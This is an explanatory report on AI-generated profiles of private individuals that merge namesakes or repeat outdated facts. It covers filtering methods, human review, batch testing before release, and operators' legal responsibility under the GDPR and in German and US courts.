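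2. People label every claim as correct or false.
3. For each profile, software finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims. This equals the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if there are none.
4. The software sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest. For an error target of 10%, it picks the 90th.
5. In every new profile, it keeps only the claims that score above that cut-off.

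Suppose Berg's draft is one of the 99. Its three false claims score 0.85 (the conviction), 0.80 (the Northside job) and 0.60 (the accident), so the draft's cut-off is 0.85. If only four of its seven true claims score higher than that, removing all the false claims also removes three true ones.

The position to pick depends on the number of labelled profiles:

position = (labelled profiles + 1) × (1 − error target), rounded up

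With 99 profiles and a 10% target, the chosen cut-off is the 90th lowest of the profiles' own cut-offs, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If a new profile comes from the same system and the same kind of people as the 99, its own cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the chosen cut-off removes all the new profile's false claims.

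Strict targets need many labelled profiles. With 99 profiles, a 1% target requires the highest cut-off on the list. A 0.1% target, which is closer to what a claim about a criminal conviction calls for, needs at least 999. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only way to guarantee the target is to remove every claim.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, on average, at least 90% of similar profiles will have no false claims left. This is stricter than having 90% of claims correct, because a single false claim makes a profile count as a failure. The average is taken over all the sets of labelled profiles a publisher might collect, so an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled texts at random, set the cut-off on one half and tested it on the other. The share of texts without errors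 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the splits.

The average can also hide a group that the filter protects badly. Suppose a publisher filters 1,000 profiles, 100 of them about people who share a name with someone in the same town. If 95% of the other 900 profiles are free of false claims but only 45% of these 100 are, the overall figure is 90%. The guarantee holds, although 55 of the 100 people in Berg's position have a false claim in their profile.

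Researchers have measured smaller gaps of this kind. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a basic conformal filter to biographies with an 80% target. The filter succeeded for 85% of the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, but only 74% of those with the least-viewed. With a 90% target, the figures were 91% and 87%. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) found that guarantees also failed within demographic groups.

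One remedy is to let the cut-off vary between groups. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, did this with 8,516 biographies, grouping them by how often people had viewed each subject's Wikipedia page. This made the protection even across groups, but it removed a larger share of the claims in biographies of obscure people. Private individuals have no such page, so a publisher might instead group them by how common their name is or how many pages mention them. Each group needs its own labelled profiles, and no grouping can guarantee that Berg's profile is correct.

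The guarantee can fail when the filter is applied to text from a new source. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to text from other models. The share of error-free texts could fall below the target. It also fell sharply when they replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the labelled examples used to set the cut-offs restored the share to the target, but the filter then left many more texts empty.

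Details from a namesake's record also produce plausible false claims. A publisher that sets its cut-off using people with distinctive names should therefore expect the filter to fail for Berg. If a publisher starts drawing on people-search sites, it needs newly labelled profiles.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. If the people labelling the 99 profiles accept any claim that has a source, the filter will be tuned to keep supported claims, including true claims about namesakes. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples shows a related problem. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four men of that name, with a warning that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered version left out the warning and kept only correct claims about one of them, a blues guitarist called Sleepy John Estes.

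### How much the filters remove

In Mohri and Hashimoto's test, only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. Cherian and colleagues faced a harder trade-off with GPT-3.5. When they tried to keep 80% of the claims, they could rarely guarantee more than a 50% chance that a biography had no errors. They therefore allowed up to three false claims per biography, a standard that Berg's draft would meet without filtering.

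Noh and colleagues compared three filters on biographies written by older GPT models. At a target of 90%, the basic filter kept 1% of the claims and Cherian and colleagues' method kept 11%. Noh and colleagues' own filter kept 25%, partly because it combined the scores of three models.

The method also judges the claims in a text together. It starts with the most certain claim, multiplies the probabilities that each claim is correct, and stops before the product falls below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.90, it would keep ten claims that are each 99% certain (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), but only two that are each 95% certain (0.95² ≈ 0.903). A long profile therefore needs very strong evidence for every claim.

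Filtering removes less from the answers of systems that search. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered GPT-6 Luna's answers to three sets of 60 questions. The model decided for itself when to search again. Their earlier paper, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), tested older models that followed a fixed search procedure.

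| Filtered text | Claims kept at a 90% target |
|---|---|
| Biographies, basic filter (Noh and colleagues) | 1% |
| Biographies, Cherian and colleagues' method | 11% |
| Biographies, Noh and colleagues' own filter | 25% |
| Answers after a fixed search procedure (*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) | 20% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Luna's answers after its own searches (Rehman and Yeh) | 36% to 70% |

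Short answers to factual questions differ from biographies, so the last two rows are only a rough guide to what a profile would lose.

An empty text contains no false claims, so these methods count it as a success. At the 90% target, the filter left between 20% and 49% of GPT-6 Luna's answers empty. On the hardest set of questions, about 51% of the answers still contained something, and 85% of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers as well gives a success rate of about 92%:

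0.49 + 0.51 × 0.85 ≈ 0.92

Readers see only the non-empty answers, and about 15% of those had at least one unsupported claim. A publisher should therefore report how many profiles the filter left empty and how many of the others still contain errors.

### Softening a claim

A less specific claim is often safer than the original and more useful than nothing. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. A model splits its text into claims and rates its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of vaguer versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that meets a confidence cut-off. An exact birth date might become a month, a year or a decade. If no version meets the cut-off, the system drops the claim.

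The team tested five models on two sets of factual writing tasks, one of them biographies. When both methods kept the same share of information, softening claims generally left fewer errors than deleting them. Softening did up to 36% better on a measure that combines errors across all cut-offs.

Publishers can soften uncertain claims about jobs and dates. For example, "Berg works at Northside" can become "Berg has worked at Northside", which an old staff page supports. But softening an accusation can make it worse. If a fraud conviction belongs to Berg's namesake, "Berg has been in trouble with the law" is just as false as "Berg has a fraud conviction", and it leaves readers to imagine the offence. Softening can't resolve doubt about identity, so in those cases the publisher should drop the claim or have someone investigate it.

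### Ten scholars and two reviewers

Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues' study of an AI agent at the University of Illinois Chicago shows how human review works in practice. Staff of the university's support programme for early-career researchers have to document what the researchers achieve afterwards. They estimated that compiling one scholar's record by hand took 15 hours.

The agent started with a scholar's name, institution and grant records. It searched five research databases and the open web, then compiled a dossier of findings, each meant to have a source. A separate step looked for gaps, duplicates, contradictions and weak sources, and the agent tried to fix these problems in its next round. The main model was GPT-5.1, which is no longer current.

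For ten scholars, the agent produced 507 findings, not counting publications, which it took directly from databases. Two staff members reviewed all of them without seeing each other's decisions. They opened each finding's source, then accepted, edited or rejected the finding. Arvan and colleagues call a finding usable if both reviewers accepted or edited it.

Both reviewers kept 414 findings (81.7%), both rejected 31, and they split on the other 62. They accepted 75% of the findings without changes. Each reviewer spent a median of 14 minutes per scholar. Career history had the highest share of usable findings, at 97%, while community benefits and policy effects had the lowest, at 65% each.

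The reviewers made the same decision to keep or reject on 445 of the 507 findings, or 88%. That sounds high, but one reviewer kept 89.9% of the findings and the other 85.6%, so they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.878 − 0.784) ÷ (1 − 0.784) ≈ 0.43

Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. Which findings were kept depended a lot on who reviewed them. Working alone, the more lenient reviewer would have kept about 42 findings that the stricter one rejected, and the stricter reviewer would have kept about 20 that the more lenient one rejected. Much of the disagreement was about standards, such as how large a role a scholar must play in a project for its grant to count.

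At least one reviewer rejected each of the remaining 93 findings, for these reasons:

| Main cause of rejection | Findings |
|---|---|
| Weak source, such as a directory of doctors | 33 |
| Not a completed achievement, or overstated | 22 |
| The scholar's role was too small | 16 |
| No source given | 8 |
| Wrong category | 8 |
| Broken or mismatched link | 4 |
| Irrelevant to the scholar's work | 2 |

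Almost half of the rejections (45) were about sources. Software can catch some of these. After the study, the team wrote a simple rule-based filter that would have flagged 21 of the 507 findings, including every rejected finding that had no source.

The usable rate measures how much of the draft the staff could work with, and factual precision could be higher or lower. The reviewers rejected some findings that were probably true, such as a scholar's ordinary work with patients, because they were not achievements of the kind the programme reports. They counted edited findings as usable even if the agent's version had contained a mistake, and a false finding with a respectable source could also pass.

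The study did not ask the scholars to check the findings about them. Reviewers could tag a rejected finding as out of date or about the wrong person, but neither appears among the final causes. Perhaps the agent made no such mistakes, since it had grant records to identify each scholar, or perhaps the reviewers couldn't detect them. If a university page still lists a post that a scholar has left, a reviewer who opens the page will find the claim confirmed. The 97% for career history could include errors like this, and counting them would require asking the scholars.

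### The limits of human review

At fourteen minutes per scholar and about 45 findings in a typical dossier, a reviewer spent roughly 19 seconds on each finding, including opening the source. That is enough time to see whether a page mentions a grant, but not to find out whether a court report is about a particular physiotherapist or another woman with the same name.

Human review is also too slow for large publishers. Reviewing 10,000 profiles at 14 minutes each takes about 2,300 hours, so a site that produced that many every day would need around 290 full-time reviewers. An AI search summary has to appear within seconds, so no one can review it first.

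A publisher can save time by having people review only the claims that could do serious harm. It should choose these by subject matter as well as by the model's confidence, because a system that has mistaken the fraudster for Berg may assign high confidence to the false claim. The publisher could send every claim about a crime, professional misconduct or an injury to a reviewer, and publish a claim about a swimming prize automatically.

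Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. "Berg left Northside Clinic in 2023 after a conviction for fraud" reads as a coherent story, so a reviewer may not check whether both halves are about the same woman. Mistakes are easier to see if each claim appears on its own line, next to the passage cited for it. Reviewers may also grow careless if nearly everything they check is correct. A publisher can measure how many errors they miss by mixing in claims it knows to be false. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, they are probably missing about a fifth of similar errors.

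More reviewers, like more sources, help only if their mistakes are independent. If neither of two reviewers knows that there are two Anna Bergs, the second will probably approve the claim about the conviction for the same reason as the first. It is better to ask a reviewer what on the page shows that it is about our Anna Berg than whether the page supports the claim. If only her name and age match, someone has to look for a court record with a full date of birth, or drop the claim.

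### Showing the draft to the subject

Berg could correct the three errors in her draft in a few minutes. Asking her before publication also spares her having to find the profile later and persuade someone to change it.

The main problem is that many people don't reply. According to Arvan and colleagues, only 11.9% of requests for information at their centre got a response. At a second centre, 8 of the 20 investigators invited to help write profiles of their projects never responded, and at a third, 67% of those invited completed a survey. If the subjects who reply correct 90% of the false claims in their profiles, and their profiles have as many errors as everyone else's, their corrections would remove only about 11% of all false claims at a response rate of 11.9%, and about 60% at a rate of 67%.

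These people all had ties to the institution that was asking. An unknown website might get fewer replies, since a message containing personal details and a link looks like a scam. But someone who sees a false fraud conviction beside her name has a strong reason to answer. Checking a draft is also less work than writing a record from scratch, and Arvan and colleagues plan to try this with their scholars.

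If Berg doesn't answer, the publisher knows no more about the conviction than before, and she may never have received the message. A cautious rule would be to publish only the claims that were safe enough without her reply.

The publisher may also contact the wrong person. A system that has mixed up two women may have mixed up their email addresses too. It could then send the physiotherapist's home address and work history to the fraudster, or details of the court case to the physiotherapist's employer. The first message should contain as little personal information as possible, and the publisher should confirm who has answered before sending the draft.

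Subjects can have a right to check the facts without a right to veto them, since they sometimes have reasons to deny true claims. Advance notice of a journalistic investigation may give someone time to hide evidence, but that is a weak reason not to ask a private individual about routine facts, such as where a physiotherapist works. A stronger objection is that checking is work for people who never asked for a profile, and they would have to repeat it for every site that writes one. A publisher that lacks the resources to check a profile itself or have the subject check it can still decide not to publish.

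### Testing a batch before release

Before releasing a large batch of profiles, a publisher can check a random sample of the finished text. Suppose it checks 300 claims and finds no errors. If 1% of all the claims in the batch were false, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below about 1%, but the sample can't show that it is much lower. In a batch of 1,000 profiles with 20 claims each, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 200 false claims.

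The table gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For a sample without errors, dividing 3 by the number of claims gives a quick approximation of this rate.

| Claims checked | No errors found | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that the sampled claims are independent, so they should come from different profiles. Checking 20 claims in each of 15 profiles would also give 300 claims, but they would cover only 15 people. Even if none of those 15 had been confused with a namesake, up to 18% of the people in the batch might have been.

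A single error rate is also too crude. A random sample of 300 claims might include only ten about accidents, crimes or disputes. Finding no errors in those ten would still allow an error rate of 26% for such claims. The publisher should therefore sample identity, date and event errors separately, and set a stricter limit where errors do more harm. For example:

| Type of error | What to check | Release only if | Rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
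|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: facts about a namesake | 300 profiles, looking at every source | There are no errors | 1% of profiles |
| Date: a former job or address given as current | 300 claims about the present | There are at most eight errors | 5% of such claims |
| Event: wrong person, wrong role or missing outcome | 300 claims about ordinary events | There are no errors | 1% of such claims |

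Someone should check every accusation rather than a sample. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 is false would take a sample of about 3,000 with no false ones, and many batches won't contain that many accusations.

The people who check the sample must be able to recognise an error. If they catch only half of the identity errors, finding none in 300 profiles rules out rates above about 2%, not 1%. Some of the subjects should therefore help with the checking, and the publisher should report how many of them it couldn't reach.

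The publisher should set the sample size, the limits and the stopping rule before anyone sees the results. A reasonable rule is to stop the release as soon as a check exceeds its limit. The team then finds the cause and corrects the whole batch, since correcting only the errors in the sample would leave the same faults in the other profiles. It then draws a new sample from different profiles.

Drawing new samples until one passes defeats the test. A batch in which 1% of claims are false has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-claim test once, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The test can also fail a good batch. If only 0.1% of claims are false, a sample of 300 still has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. To pass reliably, a publisher has to get the true rate well below the limit. It also needs to test again whenever it changes the model, the sources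 or the kind of people it profiles.

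## Responsibility for false claims and their correction

Suppose a website publishes Anna Berg's draft profile unchanged, and a clinic that was about to hire her reads that she has a fraud conviction. The newspaper that covered the trial did nothing wrong, because it reported accurately on a different Anna Berg. The false statement first appeared in the profile, so Berg has to complain to the company that runs the profile system, which may answer that it only provides a tool.

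### Whose statement a profile is

If the operator is the author of a profile, it is responsible for false claims from publication, much as a newspaper is. If it only provides a tool, it is closer to a search engine. In that case, the publishers of the source pages are responsible for them, readers have to check what they read, and the operator has to act only when someone points out an error.

In Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), lawyers set out the case for treating operators as intermediaries. Software writes each summary on request, using pages that other people published, and search engines have always relied on software to rank and arrange results. An operator liable for every sentence might remove lawful material to be safe. Operators also warn users that AI makes mistakes, and many provide links they can check.

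The argument for treating the operator as the author is that the operator chooses the model, the sources and the instructions, and nobody else can stop the system from merging two women into one profile. If the profile is not the operator's statement, it is nobody's, and Berg has no one to hold responsible.

A warning also helps readers more than the people described. A clinic that reads "AI can make mistakes" may investigate, or it may choose another applicant, in which case Berg misses out on the job. Even a careful reader could miss the error, because the link leads to a real court report about a woman called Anna Berg.

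A middle position makes the operator liable only after a complaint, but then requires it to check the disputed claim properly. The operator doesn't have to check everything in advance. However, this approach doesn't address harm done before the complaint or help people who never learn that a profile of them exists.

### Accuracy and correction under the GDPR

Responsibility under European data protection law largely does not depend on authorship. The GDPR's duties fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company that compiles profiles is normally a controller even if it copied every word from somewhere else.

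The accuracy principle, which noyb relies on in the Holmen complaint, covers outdated data as well as data that were never true. Whether data are accurate depends on their purpose. Northside's old staff list may be accurate in an archive of past web pages but inaccurate in a current directory of physiotherapists.

The regulation also gives people rights they can use against a controller:

| Right | What it would mean for Berg |
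|---|---|
| Information (Article 14) | The company tells her that it holds data about her and where they came from, usually within a month |
| Access (Article 15) | She gets a copy of the data and any available information about the source |
| Rectification (Article 16) | The company corrects the Northside entry, or adds an acquittal to a record of an arrest |
| Erasure (Article 17) | The company deletes data that it processes unlawfully or no longer needs |
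| Restriction (Article 18) | The company stops using the conviction while it checks whether the claim is about her |
| Notification (Article 19) | The company tells those who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

A controller normally has one month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex. The duty to inform people has an exception for disproportionate effort. A site with millions of profiles is likely to invoke it, in which case Berg may never find out that she has something to correct.

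Criminal records have stricter rules. Under Article 10, a private company may process data about convictions only if EU or national law allows it and provides safeguards. News organisations can often rely on national exemptions for journalism, but a site that generates profiles of private people may not qualify. It might then have no right to publish the conviction, even in a profile of the woman who committed the fraud.

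Erasure has limits too, because the law protects freedom of expression and information. The EU's Court of Justice has set some of these limits in cases about search results. In *Google Spain* (2014), it held that a man could, in principle, have Google remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts from searches for his name, even though the notices were lawful and stayed on the newspaper's website. Berg could make a similar argument about an accurate report of her 2011 dismissal.

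*GC and Others* (2019) concerned pages that described an earlier stage of criminal proceedings. The court ruled that even if a search engine may keep the links, it must respond to a removal request by arranging the results to reflect the current legal position, with pages about the outcome first. Applied to a profile, this would mean that an operator could not keep an arrest and leave out the acquittal once the subject had complained.

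Under *TU and RE v Google* (2022), a search engine must remove a link if the person shows that the information is manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. The search engine does not have to investigate for them. Berg can show that a job claim is outdated with a letter from Northside. It is harder for her when a namesake's conviction is attributed to her, because the best evidence is the other woman's date of birth, which Berg may have no way to obtain.

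### The German rulings

The GDPR protects people but not companies, so two Munich publishers had to rely on German civil law when they sued Google. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the online shop Verlagshaus24. The AI Overview for that search said the business was known for dubious practices, described how the supposed scam worked, and told customers what to do.

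The Overview had confused the publishers with other firms. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers. The publishers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. On February 10 a search still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

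On May 28, 2026, Munich's Regional Court I issued a preliminary injunction that prohibits Google from repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). Each breach can cost up to €250,000. The court held that the Overview was Google's own content because Google's software had evaluated the sources, combined them in its own words, and made connections that none of them contained.

German courts had earlier not required search engines to check pages in advance, partly because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court did not consider AI Overviews similarly necessary, since ordinary links already make the web searchable. Google could also compare an Overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.

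Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can open the links. The court answered that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. The Overview read as a complete answer, with no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. If Google had to act only on those, the publishers would have no remedy for a false claim that takes some checking to disprove, because they could not sue the source websites, which had never made the claim.

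The judgment also made the burden of proof depend on how damaging a claim was. Google had to prove claims that seriously damaged a reputation, and the court found its evidence, mainly anonymous customer reviews, insufficient. The claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, and the publishers lost on that point because they had offered no evidence against it. By the same reasoning, a site would probably have to prove Berg's conviction, while Berg would have to disprove a wrong but harmless job title.

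The publishers also lost on an accusation that the Overview did not state but that readers might infer. Under German law, a court can prohibit an implied claim only if it is factual and readers are bound to draw it from the text. "Police questioned Anna Berg after a bus accident" makes many people suspect her, but a court might well decide that readers are not bound to conclude she was at fault.

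Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google would appeal the ruling, which was not yet final. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general. German procedure does not allow injunction cases to go to the Federal Court of Justice, so Google can appeal only as far as Munich's Higher Regional Court.

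On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in a consumer association's case against Aesthetify, a German company offering beauty treatments. The chatbot on its website had wrongly presented the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026 and the court had allowed an appeal, which could take the case to the federal court.

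In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the view that operators are responsible for what their systems produce. He also cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt ruling on an AI Overview. The courts agree less than this suggests. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed a claim brought by surgeons.

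On June 1, 2026, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about AI texts that named a company's perfumes and pointed users to cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court did not treat the texts as Google's own commercial communication because they kept largely to the search results, linked each statement to a source, and looked to users like a search format. This was a trademark case, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling.

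The two decisions suggest that an operator's liability may depend on how the error arose. A profile that merges two Anna Bergs resembles the Munich Overview, because no source contains the false claim. A profile that accurately repeats Northside's outdated staff page and links to it is closer to the Berlin texts. If courts follow that distinction, outdated claims will be harder to challenge as the operator's own statements, and a private individual may do better to use the right to rectification.

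### Defamation in the United States

American operators might try to rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information provided by others. In a post republished as Spill's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that the law does not protect a company from liability for text its own AI generates, because the company is at least partly responsible for creating that information. His argument is strong when the software merges details about different people into one profile, but weaker when it only quotes a false sentence from another site.

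A plaintiff in a defamation case generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. In most states, a private figure has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

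In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court explained why defamation law treats public figures and private individuals differently. Public figures can usually reach an audience to answer a false claim, and most have accepted public attention, but neither is true of Berg. However, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence may have to show actual losses, at least if the statement concerns a public matter. If a clinic rejects Berg without giving a reason, she has little evidence of such a loss.

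**Walters v. OpenAI.** In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host who supports gun rights, had been accused of embezzling from the group. Walters had no part in the case.

In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had seen warnings about errors, an earlier answer had stated that ChatGPT could not open the link he gave it, and he soon established that the accusation was false. He never published the accusation, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no losses.

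The court considered Walters a public figure and found no actual malice. It also found that he had not shown negligence, which makes the ruling relevant to private individuals. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. The court did not consider releasing a system that sometimes makes false statements negligent in itself.

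Berg could try to fill that gap by naming a precaution the operator neglected, such as checking more than a name and an age before publishing an accusation, or responding to her complaint. Her case would also differ from Walters's if the clinic had believed the profile. The decision does not bind courts in other states, or even other trial courts in Georgia.

**Keene v. Google.** According to James Keene's complaint, Google stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene is an author whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. While in prison for drug dealing, he befriended a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, to gather information for the FBI. Google probably confused him with Hall, who is serving life for kidnapping. If so, it made the same kind of mistake that Copilot made about the court reporter Martin Bernklau.

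In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed part of the lawsuit to continue. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google had argued that its Overviews were not statements of fact, citing a notice that AI "may include mistakes". The parties disputed whether the notice had appeared at all, and the judge could not settle that question at this stage of the case. A court at this stage considers whether the allegations would be enough to support the claim if they were true, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed Keene.

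Keene's amended complaint, filed on October 14, alleges that he complained to Google several times from May 2025 onwards and that the company privately apologised for an AI error. It also alleges that false claims continued to appear in Overviews, including one in June 2026 that he was serving life in a North Carolina prison and one in September that he was a former "drug-dealing kingpin". None of these allegations has yet been proved.

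The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only in connection with a particular matter, so he has to prove actual malice. His complaints to Google are therefore central to his case. An operator may not know about an error when its software first produces it, but it is harder for the operator to claim ignorance after an apology. Google could still argue that each Overview is a new text that no employee has seen.

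**Starbuck v. Google.** Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in a Delaware court in October 2025. He alleged that its AI models had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes and had cited news reports that did not exist. Google responded that most of the claims concerned errors by its older chatbot, Bard, and that it had addressed those errors in 2023. It added that a determined user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. Because Starbuck is a well-known commentator, he would probably count as a public figure and have to prove actual malice.

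These three cases are little guide to how a court would judge a private individual's claim under the negligence standard. Only the Georgia ruling addressed negligence, and its facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Jeffery Battle's case against Microsoft might have been a better test of conflation, but it went to private arbitration. Private plaintiffs also have less money for a long lawsuit, and most states require them to sue within one to three years, which can pass before they hear about the profile.

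### Profiles used for hiring or credit

A person doesn't need to prove defamation if a profile falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law of 1970. The act applies to reports about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life if a company supplies them for decisions on credit, insurance or employment, among other purposes.

A company that supplies such reports must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". If the person disputes an item, the company generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify. For employment reports that contain damaging public records, it must either notify the person when it sends the report or maintain strict procedures to keep the records complete and current. Reporting an arrest without its outcome would clearly risk breaking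 that rule.

A clinic considering Berg for a job would also have to get her written permission before ordering a report, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She would then learn about the false conviction while there was still time to challenge it. The act also bars reports from including most negative information more than seven years old, other than convictions, except for jobs paying $75,000 or more. Her 2011 dismissal would usually be too old to include in 2026, even though it is true.

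Whether the act applies depends on the purpose for which a company collects or supplies the information, or expects others to use it. Many people-search sites forbid customers to use their profiles for hiring or credit, but the act may still apply if the company markets the profiles for those purposes. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold profiles to recruiters and employers without following the act. If a manager types Berg's name into a general chatbot, the act probably does not apply, which would leave Berg without its protections even though the harm is the same.

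Thomas Robins sued Spokeo over a profile that, according to his complaint, got almost everything wrong. It described him as married with children, in his fifties, employed, fairly wealthy and holding a graduate degree. These claims would not look damaging to most readers, but Robins was out of work and argued that they made him seem overqualified for some jobs and unlikely to move for others.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a violation of the act is not automatically enough to sue in federal court. The plaintiff also needs a "concrete" injury, which must be real but can be intangible. The court gave a wrong postcode as an example of an error unlikely to cause concrete harm. It sent the case back to the appeals court, which ruled in 2017 that Robins had alleged a concrete injury, because employers may well use the kinds of details that were allegedly wrong in his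 profile. This ruling concerned his right to sue and did not establish that Spokeo had broken the law.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the rule to false matches between namesakes. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, without checking other details such as birth dates. It flagged 8,185 people in the lawsuit as possible matches. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages for the false match. The other 6,332 suffered no concrete harm from it, because the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files. Berg would similarly have little basis to sue in federal court over a false conviction stored in her profile until someone received it.

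In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in an advisory opinion that matching records to people by name alone does not meet the act's accuracy standard. The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act did not change, so Berg could still argue that matching by name alone is unreasonable, but she could not cite the opinion as current policy. The factual argument remains strong because a matching name is weak evidence of identity.

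### What must change after a complaint

Suppose Berg complains and the operator agrees that the claims about the conviction and the job at Northside are false. Deleting both sentences may fix the page only temporarily, because the system can restore them at its next update unless the operator also corrects whatever caused the errors.

| What may need to change | Fraud conviction | Job at Northside |
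|---|---|---|
| Published text | Delete the claim | Add that the job ended in 2023 |
| Stored record | Mark the court report as being about someone else | Store the end date and the evidence for it |
| Source page | Nothing, because the report is accurate | Northside removes or dates the old entry |
| Copies | Other sites and search engines delete the claim | Other sites and search engines add the end date |
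| Model | Test whether it repeats the claim without a search | Test whether it still gives the old job |

If the operator deletes every trace of the conviction, the system will have no record that it rejected the court report. It may then find the report again and restore the claim, which could explain why false results about Battle and Bernklau returned after Microsoft had removed them. The operator should therefore keep a short internal note that the court report is not about the subject of the biography. Because the note is personal data, it should contain only what the software needs to reject the page.

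Only the publisher of a source page can change it. Northside can delete Berg's entry in minutes if someone there answers her email. She has no reason to ask the newspaper to delete an accurate report about another woman, but she might ask it to add the defendant's age or occupation so that readers can tell the two women apart. Even this addition could be unfair to the defendant if the conviction is old.

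Copies can outlast the original, especially in directories that are never updated. The operator knows which customers and partner sites it sent the profile to, so it can notify them more easily than Berg can. But it cannot reach everyone who copied the text without permission, so Berg may have to send the same request to each of those sites.

The model itself needs correcting only if it produces the error without reading a page. Developers cannot find and delete a sentence inside a model, because training spreads information across a huge number of internal values. They can retrain the model on corrected text, adjust it after training, or filter its output. Retraining is expensive, and adjustments can damage related knowledge or fail when a user words the question differently. Because models rarely retain information about private individuals, it usually makes more sense to fix the search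 and the stored record first.

The operator should then test the correction. Generated text varies, so a single answer that omits the conviction proves little. The operator needs 59 such answers in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the system still repeats the conviction in 5% or more of its answers. The operator should also vary the wording of the questions, for instance by adding Berg's town, her old employer or the word "fraud".

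The Munich court took a similar view. Google argued that the disputed Overviews no longer appeared, and by then a new version warned users not to confuse the publishers with a dubious business. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the false claims again and Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty.

### Blocking a name

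An operator that cannot reliably remove a false claim about a person may stop its system from writing that person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, both of whom the chatbot had falsely accused. The name David Mayer had the same effect for a time because, according to OpenAI, one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

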